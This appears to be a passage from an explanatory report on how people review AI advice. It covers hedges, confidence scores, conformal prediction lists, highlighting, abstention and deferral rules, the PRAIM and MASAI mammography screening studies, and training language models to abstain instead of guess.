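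Another advantage of the maths problems is that everything needed to check a solution is on the page, whereas the recommendation to stop dabigatran depends on a separate lab record. A verifier that reads only the recommendation can't tell whether the true clearance is 29 or 59, just as the reward model without the passage could not detect an invented quotation. To stand in for the duty doctor, the verifier would need access to the same records and a limit on how many it could open.

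## Showing uncertainty: hedged wording, confidence scores and short lists

An AI system often estimates how likely its advice is to be wrong, and designers can show the reviewer that estimate in several forms. The duty doctor's screen might read "I'm not sure, but it seems best to stop dabigatran" or "Stop dabigatran (72% confident)". It might instead list every option the system can't rule out, or highlight the part of the advice the system is least sure of.

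### Hedged wording

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedged wording on 404 people recruited online. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A fourth group had no AI.

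| | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |

When the AI hedged in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without AI were the most accurate and the fastest, but the AI tested was wrong half the time, and few real systems are wrong that often.

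Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In an exploratory analysis, both the catch rate and the false rejection rate were higher for hedged answers than for unhedged ones. In the first-person group, the catch rate was 52.0% compared with 43.6%, and the false rejection rate was 10.8% compared with 7.8%. In the impersonal group, the catch rate was 48.0% compared with 32.8%, and the false rejection rate was 16.9% compared with 5.2%.

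If those rates held for a more accurate AI, first-person hedges placed at random would do more harm than good once the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 43%. A more accurate AI therefore has to hedge mainly on the answers it gets wrong.

The first-person hedges also seem to have made people wary of the whole system. People who saw them caught 43.6% of the errors in answers without a hedge, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Those who saw first-person hedges also reported less desire to use the system. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of them pointed to the AI's own limits, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges, who more often pointed to hard questions or conflicting sources.

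The exact phrase may matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

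### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

A language model assigns a probability to its answer, but its text may give the reader little idea of it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

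The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

In this experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, which takes about half a minute to read, an eighth of the duty doctor's time. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Across all three models, the AUC for spotting right answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest versions, a difference that could easily be chance.

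Steyvers and colleagues then selected cases from their existing data in which the wording matched the model's probability, with "I'm not sure" when the probability was low and "I'm sure" when it was high. They did not run a new test. In the selected cases, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The hedge showed them which answers to doubt, but they had no way to find better ones. The duty doctor has a way to do this, because she can open the lab record.

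### Confidence scores

A percentage is more precise than a phrase, but a reviewer can't easily tell whether it is accurate. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared people who saw well-calibrated scores with people who saw scores that were too high or too low. People accepted 28.2% of the wrong advice when the scores were well calibrated and 41.3% when they were too high. Only about a quarter of the people who saw scores that were too high recognised the problem.

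If a system marks 20 recommendations "90%", a doctor should expect two errors, or four if the system's true accuracy is 80%. To notice the difference, she would have to learn the outcome of every case and keep count. The hospital's software should do this for her.

Accurate confidence scores don't guarantee better decisions. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more right ones, and their overall performance did not improve. People who were over- or underconfident in their own judgment more often misjudged when to rely on the AI, whether or not the AI's confidence matched its accuracy.

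Calibration also leaves open whether the scores help a reviewer decide what to check. Suppose two systems each make 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. One marks every recommendation "90%". The other marks 80 of them "98%" and 20 of them "58%", and both numbers prove correct. Both systems are perfectly calibrated. A doctor with time to check 20 recommendations would come across about 2 of the 10 errors with the first system, because she can only pick at random. With the second she could check the 20 doubtful ones and come across about 8. (The graded alarms in hospitals save time in the same way.)

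### How to build a short list with a guarantee

A system can show a list of the plausible answers instead of just one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how long each list should be. It works with almost any model, and the designer chooses in advance how often the list should contain the right answer.

The designer starts with past cases that the model did not train on and whose right answers are known. The simplest score for each case is

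s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right answer),

so a high score means that the model did badly. With n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as the cut-off the one at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For a new case, the system scores every option in the same way and shows those that score no higher than the cut-off.

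Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the system shows every option that the model gives at least a 15% probability. For a breathless patient, the model might give 40% to heart failure, 35% to pneumonia, 20% to a clot in the lung and 5% to asthma. The doctor sees the first three. If the model gives 93% to pneumonia, she sees only pneumonia.

The guarantee holds because, if the new patient resembles the past ones, the right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the old and new scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the right answer is on the list. This doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, but a poor model produces long lists.

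A list that is guaranteed to contain the right answer 90% of the time meets that rate only on average over all cases. Suppose a tenth of the patients have a rare condition. If the list contains the right answer for 95% of the other patients but only 45% of this group, the average is still 90%. A doctor on a ward full of patients with the rare condition would see 90% on her screen, even though the list would miss the right answer more than half the time. The guarantee can also fail when new cases no longer resemble the old ones, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner.

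### How people use the lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants named an object in a photo that appeared for about a fifth of a second, chose the emotion in an online comment, or said what kind of thing a name referred to. For each task, one group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal list. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and the screen showed how often.

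People given conformal lists were more accurate on all three tasks than people always given three options. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. The conformal lists were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and a longer list showed that the model was less certain about the case. The lists did not consistently save time, and people without help were the fastest on the emotion task.

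The gain was largest when the list contained one option, which is a plain recommendation shown only when the model is fairly sure. On two of the three tasks, the model's top choice was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On the emotion task, the model's top choice was right 67.2% of the time. Participants also learned the right answer after every response, which few reviewers do at work.

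*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found less benefit on ordinary cases. In the study, 600 people labeled photos from a set with 1,000 categories while seeing either no predictions, the model's top choice, its top ten or a conformal list. On ordinary photos, people with conformal lists did no better than people with the top choice or the top ten, and sometimes did worse. On photos that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, conformal lists gave some advantage, especially when they were short.

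Differences in the comparison displays may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang's other groups saw a probability beside each prediction, while Cresswell's three fixed options gave no sign of the model's confidence. Some of the lists in Zhang's task were also too long to compare in four minutes. Among 25,000 ordinary photos, nearly 5% had a list of more than 100 options, though 56% had a list of at most one.

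*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two imaginary reviewers who show why the length of a list matters. An expert verifier recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, and a guesser picks from the list at random. In Cresswell's photo task, the model's top choice was right 83.3% of the time, and its top three contained the right answer 95.0% of the time. Showing three options instead of one would therefore raise the verifier's accuracy to 95.0% and lower the guesser's to 31.7%. Real reviewers are somewhere in between, and a doctor without time to investigate each option presumably performs more like the guesser.

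A designer could also require reviewers to choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large study in which people were more accurate under this rule than when they could choose freely. Apparently, people often leave the list when the right answer is on it.

But a reviewer who must choose from the list can't correct it when it lacks the right answer. If that happens in 5 cases out of 100, the reviewer gets all five wrong. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) define harm as a case where a person would have been right alone but is wrong because of the system. They offer a method for keeping such harm below a chosen rate, and find that reducing harm lowers average accuracy somewhat. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch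 errors should let them choose answers outside the list.

A doctor may not know what to do with a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use one is not clearly defined. The breathless patient's list shows that the system can't rule out a clot, but not whether the chance is 20% or 60%, which may affect the decision to start a blood thinner. A list might be more useful for deciding which experts to ask. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) used conformal lists to choose which experts' judgments to combine for each case. This improved accuracy in a simulation with real people's labels, but they did not test it with experts at work.

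### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A reviewer can learn from a hedge, a confidence score or a long list that the advice may be wrong, but she still has to find the error. A highlight shows her where to look. In the earlier formula, a person checks when p × d × L > c. A warning raises p, her estimate of the chance of an error. A good highlight also raises d, the chance that she finds the error, and lowers c, the effort of checking.

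*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights on AI-written code. Thirty programmers each did three short tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per task. For each task, the AI had already written a flawed solution. Each programmer saw one solution without highlights, one with highlights on the words and symbols to which the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on those that a programmer would probably change.

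To predict the changes, the researchers asked six other programmers to fix each solution and highlighted whatever at least four of them edited. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

| Highlights | Average minutes | Reached the time limit | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 70% | 38.3% |
| Low model probability | 9.6 | 70% | 30.0% |
| Likely human edit | 8.6 | 44% | 50.0% |

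Highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit made them significantly faster than highlighting the code to which the model gave a low probability. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Probability was a poor guide because it is low wherever the model could reasonably have continued in several ways, such as when it names a new variable. One participant "completely ignored" the low-probability highlights because there were so many.

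The useful highlights were close to an answer key because other people had already fixed the same code. A company would have to use records of past edits to predict edits to new code, and would probably do worse. But the comparison shows that a highlight should mark what a person would need to change, which can be quite different from what was hard for the model to predict. Most participants disliked a single score for the whole solution because it did not help them find the errors.

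Highlighting doubtful words had similarly mixed results for professional translators. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 24 translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, with or without highlights. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed number or a missing "not". Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors than those without. The highlights did not consistently save time. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting.

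In this study, highlights based on the model's own uncertainty worked about as well as those from a system trained on human error reports. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of it switched off and highlighted the words whose probability varied most. This is one of several measures of a model's uncertainty, and the result may not apply to others, such as the plain probability of each word.

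### Errors that no highlight marks

Highlighting uncertain passages has one main danger, which is that people may treat everything else as safe. *SpanUQ* (2026) estimates uncertainty by having a model answer the same question several times and looking for passages that change. Human judges who did not know the scores then rated 2,000 passages. They found errors in 77.7% of the 291 passages with high uncertainty and 8.6% of the rest. The errors in the second group typically occurred because the model had repeated the same false claim every time.

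By these figures, there are about 226 errors in the marked passages and 147 in the others. A reviewer who read only the marked passages would read 15% of the text and come across about 61% of the errors. For an answer with 20 passages, the duty doctor could spend 80 seconds on each of three marked passages instead of 12 seconds on each of the 20. That is a good use of four minutes, as long as she knows that about four in ten errors are in the unmarked passages.

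Measuring a model's uncertainty more finely cannot reveal an error that the model makes with full confidence. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a cooking procedure that a model made up without any dip in its probabilities, and concludes that catching such errors requires outside evidence. A display could provide some of that evidence by comparing records. For example, "Kidney clearance: 29 this morning, 51 at noon" shows the doctor a conflict that she can resolve in seconds, even if the model's advice had a confidence score of 99%.

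### Choosing a display for the time available

Whether a display of uncertainty is useful depends on how much time the reviewer has. A reviewer with only seconds can't investigate three options or follow up a hedge, so uncertain cases should probably go to someone with more time. With a few minutes, she can check one or two marked points. In Kim's experiment, people spent about 23 seconds longer on a question when the AI's answer carried an impersonal hedge, and people in the first-person group searched the web more often after a hedge. Without the extra time or a web browser, the hedge might only have made them reject more answers.

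A hospital should test displays of uncertainty as it would test explanations, under the time limit its doctors actually face. For highlights, it should count marked and unmarked errors separately. Suppose doctors catch 40% of errors without highlights, and the highlights cover 61% of errors, as in *SpanUQ*. If doctors catch 60% of the marked errors but only 5% of the unmarked ones, their overall catch rate is about 39%. The highlights would have saved them time without making patients safer, but counting only marked errors would have shown a large improvement.

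## Breast screening: AI that leaves uncertain cases to radiologists

An AI system can also withhold its advice when it is unsure and leave the case to a person. This has been tested on a large scale in breast screening. Radiologists read hundreds of mammograms (breast X-rays) a week, and only about 6 in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer.

Most European programmes use double reading. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Double reading takes a lot of scarce staff time and still misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 showing that screening detected only about 70% of cancers.

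### How the German system sorts mammograms

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the company Vara that sorts examinations into three groups.

The software tags the least suspicious examinations, about 60%, as "normal", and radiologists see the tag in their worklist. The most suspicious 1.5% trigger a "safety net". The radiologist first reads these images without advice, and if she finds nothing suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The software gives no advice on the remaining examinations. Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal.

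Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations triggered the safety net. Its alert appeared for 2,233 of them, because the software shows it only when a radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. One cancer was diagnosed for every 11 alerts shown, which is a good rate for such a rare disease.

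Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far when they write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. In most of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other might have caught some of them.

Radiologists sent 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged normal to a consensus conference. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. On average, they spent 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. At that pace, one radiologist reading every examination tagged normal in the AI group would spend about 84 hours per cancer found, compared with 1.2 hours per cancer for the group's other examinations.

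Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower than without AI. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, but by the average times above, this would have saved only about 43% of reading time, because normal-tagged examinations are quicker to read.

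### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists could also see the normal tag before deciding. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. This switching left more of the cancers in the comparison group.

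The researchers had to drop their original analysis plan. They adjusted for the pair of radiologists and for whether the AI had tagged the examination as normal, giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. The table shows how much these adjustments changed the results.

| | AI, unadjusted | No AI, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
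| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The AI group had a higher detection rate with or without adjustment. After adjustment, the increase was 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment, because the unadjusted recall rate was 16% higher with AI. The researchers checked their method in several ways, including a test that replaced the AI with a placebo and, as expected, showed almost no effect. But no adjustment can rule out every difference between the groups, and some of the researchers worked for Vara.

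About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### MASAI: a randomised trial of sorting by risk

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the AI-supported procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or more, but radiologists first read the images without the marks.

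In MASAI, the AI scores almost every examination and uses the score to set how many people read it, so it does not abstain. According to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, the researchers showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias", meant to make them more cautious about recalling low-risk women and less likely to miss cancers in high-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but recalled only 38.9%.

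*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The table combines these results with those from 2025.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
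| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than PRAIM's. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights a 12% drop in interval cancers, from 93 to 82. That drop could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This range does meet the trial's standard for showing that AI was not worse, which allowed for up to 20% more.

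The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have had about the same number of cancers. The other 65 were therefore probably cancers that ordinary screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused harm. Any harmless ones also inflate the sensitivity figure. As Sánchez points out, the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis (the detection of such harmless cancers) or deaths from breast cancer.

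MASAI also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the cases and how much from the scores and marks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, advises against averaging MASAI's results with those of two other prospective studies because the three studies addressed different questions.

### How much a system answers and how often it is wrong

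Two numbers describe a system that may abstain. Coverage is the share of all cases it answers, and the error among answered cases is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system can usually lower this error by answering fewer cases.

When a disease is rare, the error rate alone can mislead, and the share of all cancers that end up among the cases marked normal is more informative. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal, an error rate of 0.013%. But a system that tagged every woman normal would find no cancers and still be wrong only about 0.6% of the time.

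*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* gives these figures for past Norwegian examinations and a similar normal tag.

| Examinations marked normal | Share of screen-detected cancers among them | Share of interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 34.5% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 61.6% |

### Chow's rule

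Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the theory of abstention to a 1970 paper by Chow. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, E the cost of an error and A the cost of abstaining. Answering costs (1 − p) × E on average, so the system should abstain when

(1 − p) × E > A, or equivalently p < 1 − A/E.

If an error is 50 times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when it is at least 98% sure. Choosing the option with the lower expected harm in every case minimizes total expected harm, if the probabilities are accurate.

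In screening, the two kinds of error have very different costs. Let q be the probability of cancer, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. Marking an examination normal costs q × M on average, and marking it suspicious costs (1 − q) × F. The system should abstain when both exceed A, which happens when

A/M < q < 1 − A/F.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for referring an examination to a radiologist, 10 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a missed cancer. The system should then mark an examination normal if the risk of cancer is below 0.1%, mark it suspicious if the risk is above 90%, and refer it to a radiologist otherwise. PRAIM's software also has two thresholds, but the developers set them to produce roughly the intended share of normal tags and alerts instead of deriving them from explicit penalties.

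### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every referral as equally costly, although a person may do well on some uncertain cases and badly on others. Learning to defer also estimates h, the probability that the person will be right about this particular case. If T is the cost of the person's time, a referral is worthwhile when

(h − p) × E > T.

A case the AI is 70% sure about should stay with the AI if radiologists get only 60% of such cases right, but one it is 90% sure about may be worth referring if they get 99% right.

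CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is an early medical example of AI that leaves uncertain cases to clinicians. It learned the score ranges in which clinicians were more reliable than an existing AI model by comparing the model's scores and clinicians' past decisions with the final diagnoses. Its developers reported that, on past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers.

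The test with GPT-5-mini showed that choosing between people and the AI adds little if people are rarely right where the AI is wrong. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most research on learning to defer pairs one model with one person and learns a fixed rule from past decisions. Such a rule can't adjust when the radiologist is performing worse than usual or has a long queue.

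### When only 60 cases fit into the day

A radiologist who has 240 minutes a day and spends four minutes on each referred case can read 60 cases a day. If the rule refers 90, she can either spend only 2 minutes 40 seconds on each or leave 30 waiting. If she leaves 30 every day, 300 cases will be waiting after ten working days, which is five days' work.

The threshold therefore has to depend on the queue as well as on the AI's confidence. One way is to add a charge, λ, for using up a scarce place:

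(h − p) × E > T + λ.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 and the radiologist's time as a loss of 2 per case. On a quiet day, the system refers every case where her chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than 2 percentage points. On the day with 90 such cases, it raises λ until only 60 qualify, which might require a difference of more than 5 points. The 30 cases it no longer refers are those where her reading would help least.

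Because cancer is possible, it would usually be safer to let those 30 cases wait a day or send them to a colleague than to let the AI decide them. If cases often have to be delayed or passed on, the programme needs more radiologists or a better model.

Bondi and colleagues put a similar limit on a system that looks for animals in wildlife photos. The system chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy while referring no more than a set share of photos to a person. Referring 1% would cut that person's work from about 302 hours a month to 3.

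An expert can stay within a monthly limit and still be overloaded on a particular day, so *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert receives in each batch. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also adjusts the penalty for referring a case according to how busy the experts are.

### What to tell the reader when the AI abstains

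Simulations of deferral, including CoDoC's, usually assume that people judge a referred case as they would if there were no AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people, who each looked at 80 wildlife photos that the AI had deferred and said whether an animal was present. The photos came with one of four messages. The researchers had chosen the photos so that the AI was right on exactly half. (The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages.)

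| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, with its prediction | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the photo was difficult and concentrated harder. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Wrong suggestions also misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

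A later study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), found a drawback to abstaining. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat invented versions of real hospital patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For half the clinicians, the software hid wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions where the software would hide the prediction.

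| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed ones as when they saw wrong predictions. They did so even though they had to confirm beforehand that a deferral didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. They may have taken the lack of a heart failure prediction to mean that the patient didn't have heart failure, or focused on the conditions for which they did see a prediction. Missed treatments barely increased among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, but these clinicians were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so experience with such software may not be the reason.

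These results don't necessarily conflict. Bondi's system withheld its only answer, while Jabbour's withheld some answers and showed others. Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no system in real use can do, and always presented the cases without AI first.

In PRAIM, examinations without a normal tag contained about 16 cancers per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 among those with one. A radiologist who treats a missing tag as neutral will therefore underestimate the risk. Displaying that rate might help, as might displaying the AI's reason for abstaining, such as "Two kidney results disagree. No recommendation" for the duty doctor, but neither study tested such messages.

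### Harder cases for tired readers

If the AI handles the easy cases, radiologists see one difficult case after another. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. At PRAIM's average reading times, 100 examinations in the usual mix take about 84 minutes, but 100 without a normal tag take about 112. A programme that limits referrals should therefore set the limit by total reading time rather than by number of cases. In four hours a day, a radiologist can read 60 referred cases if each takes four minutes, but only 40 if each takes six.

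Fatigue could also undermine the deferral rule. The rule might refer cases where the AI is 85% accurate because radiologists used to get 90% right. If their accuracy drops to 80% after hours of hard cases, referring those cases makes errors more likely. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that keeps updating its estimates of each expert's accuracy and availability, but it uses simulated changes in performance, not tired people.

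Giving radiologists only the uncertain cases could also help, because cancer is more common among those cases and radiologists may stay more alert. In the MASAI trial, double-reading fewer examinations did not reduce cancer detection. But radiologists still read the easy cases, so the trial does not show what happens when they read only hard ones.

### Errors the AI is sure about

A rule based on confidence never refers a case that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. The Norwegian figures suggest how often this could happen. If the software marked 70% of examinations normal, these would include 34.5% of the interval cancers. Many of those cancers were probably invisible at screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20 to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

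Better software doesn't necessarily reduce these errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but the share of interval cancers that received that score stayed at about 45%.

Radiologists would learn little from reading a random sample of the cases where the AI was confident. In PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer per 7,700 examinations that the AI had tagged normal, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none that they could find. To learn more, a programme has to follow women for years and link the results to cancer records.

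Follow-up is also needed to judge the 1,156 safety-net alerts that PRAIM's radiologists rejected, because each rejection may have spared a healthy woman a recall or missed a cancer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* suggests that both happen. In that study, 22 readers settled disagreements in past British cases, with AI in place of the second radiologist. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct warnings about cancers that doctors diagnosed only later.

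## Training a language model to say it does not know

Breast-screening software abstains when its score falls between two thresholds its developers chose. A chatbot usually has no such thresholds, so it has to learn during training when to write "I don't know", but most training rewards guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

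Guessing raises a model's average score on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train a model to do well on such tests are also training it to guess.

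Some ignorance is unavoidable in a language model, which first learns from large amounts of text. A birthday, for example, follows no pattern that would let the model work it out. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage. Later training could teach it to say it does not know, but scoring answers only as right or wrong discourages this.

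### A penalty that sets the confidence needed

Their remedy is to write a confidence target, t, into the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. (This is Chow's rule with the costs expressed as exam points.)

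With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that answers with 80% confidence would lose 1 point on average, and one that answers with 95% confidence would gain half a point. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 3 points for a target of 75%, although the paper mistakenly gives 2 points for the 75% target.

The instructions have to state the target because the best behaviour depends on it. A cautious model scores well when errors lose 9 points each and badly when there is no penalty. Stating the target also makes the model easier to audit, since a tester can repeat the same questions with different targets and check whether the accuracy of the answers given stays above each target. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm of an error, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for general tests because the harm differs between uses and users. A hospital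 that uses a model for one narrow purpose could set a penalty closer to the real harm.

### Examples of refusal

The most direct way to teach a model to say it does not know is to show it examples. In R-Tuning, developers ask the model many questions, replace the answers it is unsure of with "I don't know", and train it on the result.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several kinds of reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions from the NaturalQuestions set.

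| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Examples of refusal | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Reward with a penalty of 1 for errors | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Gao and colleagues' own method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

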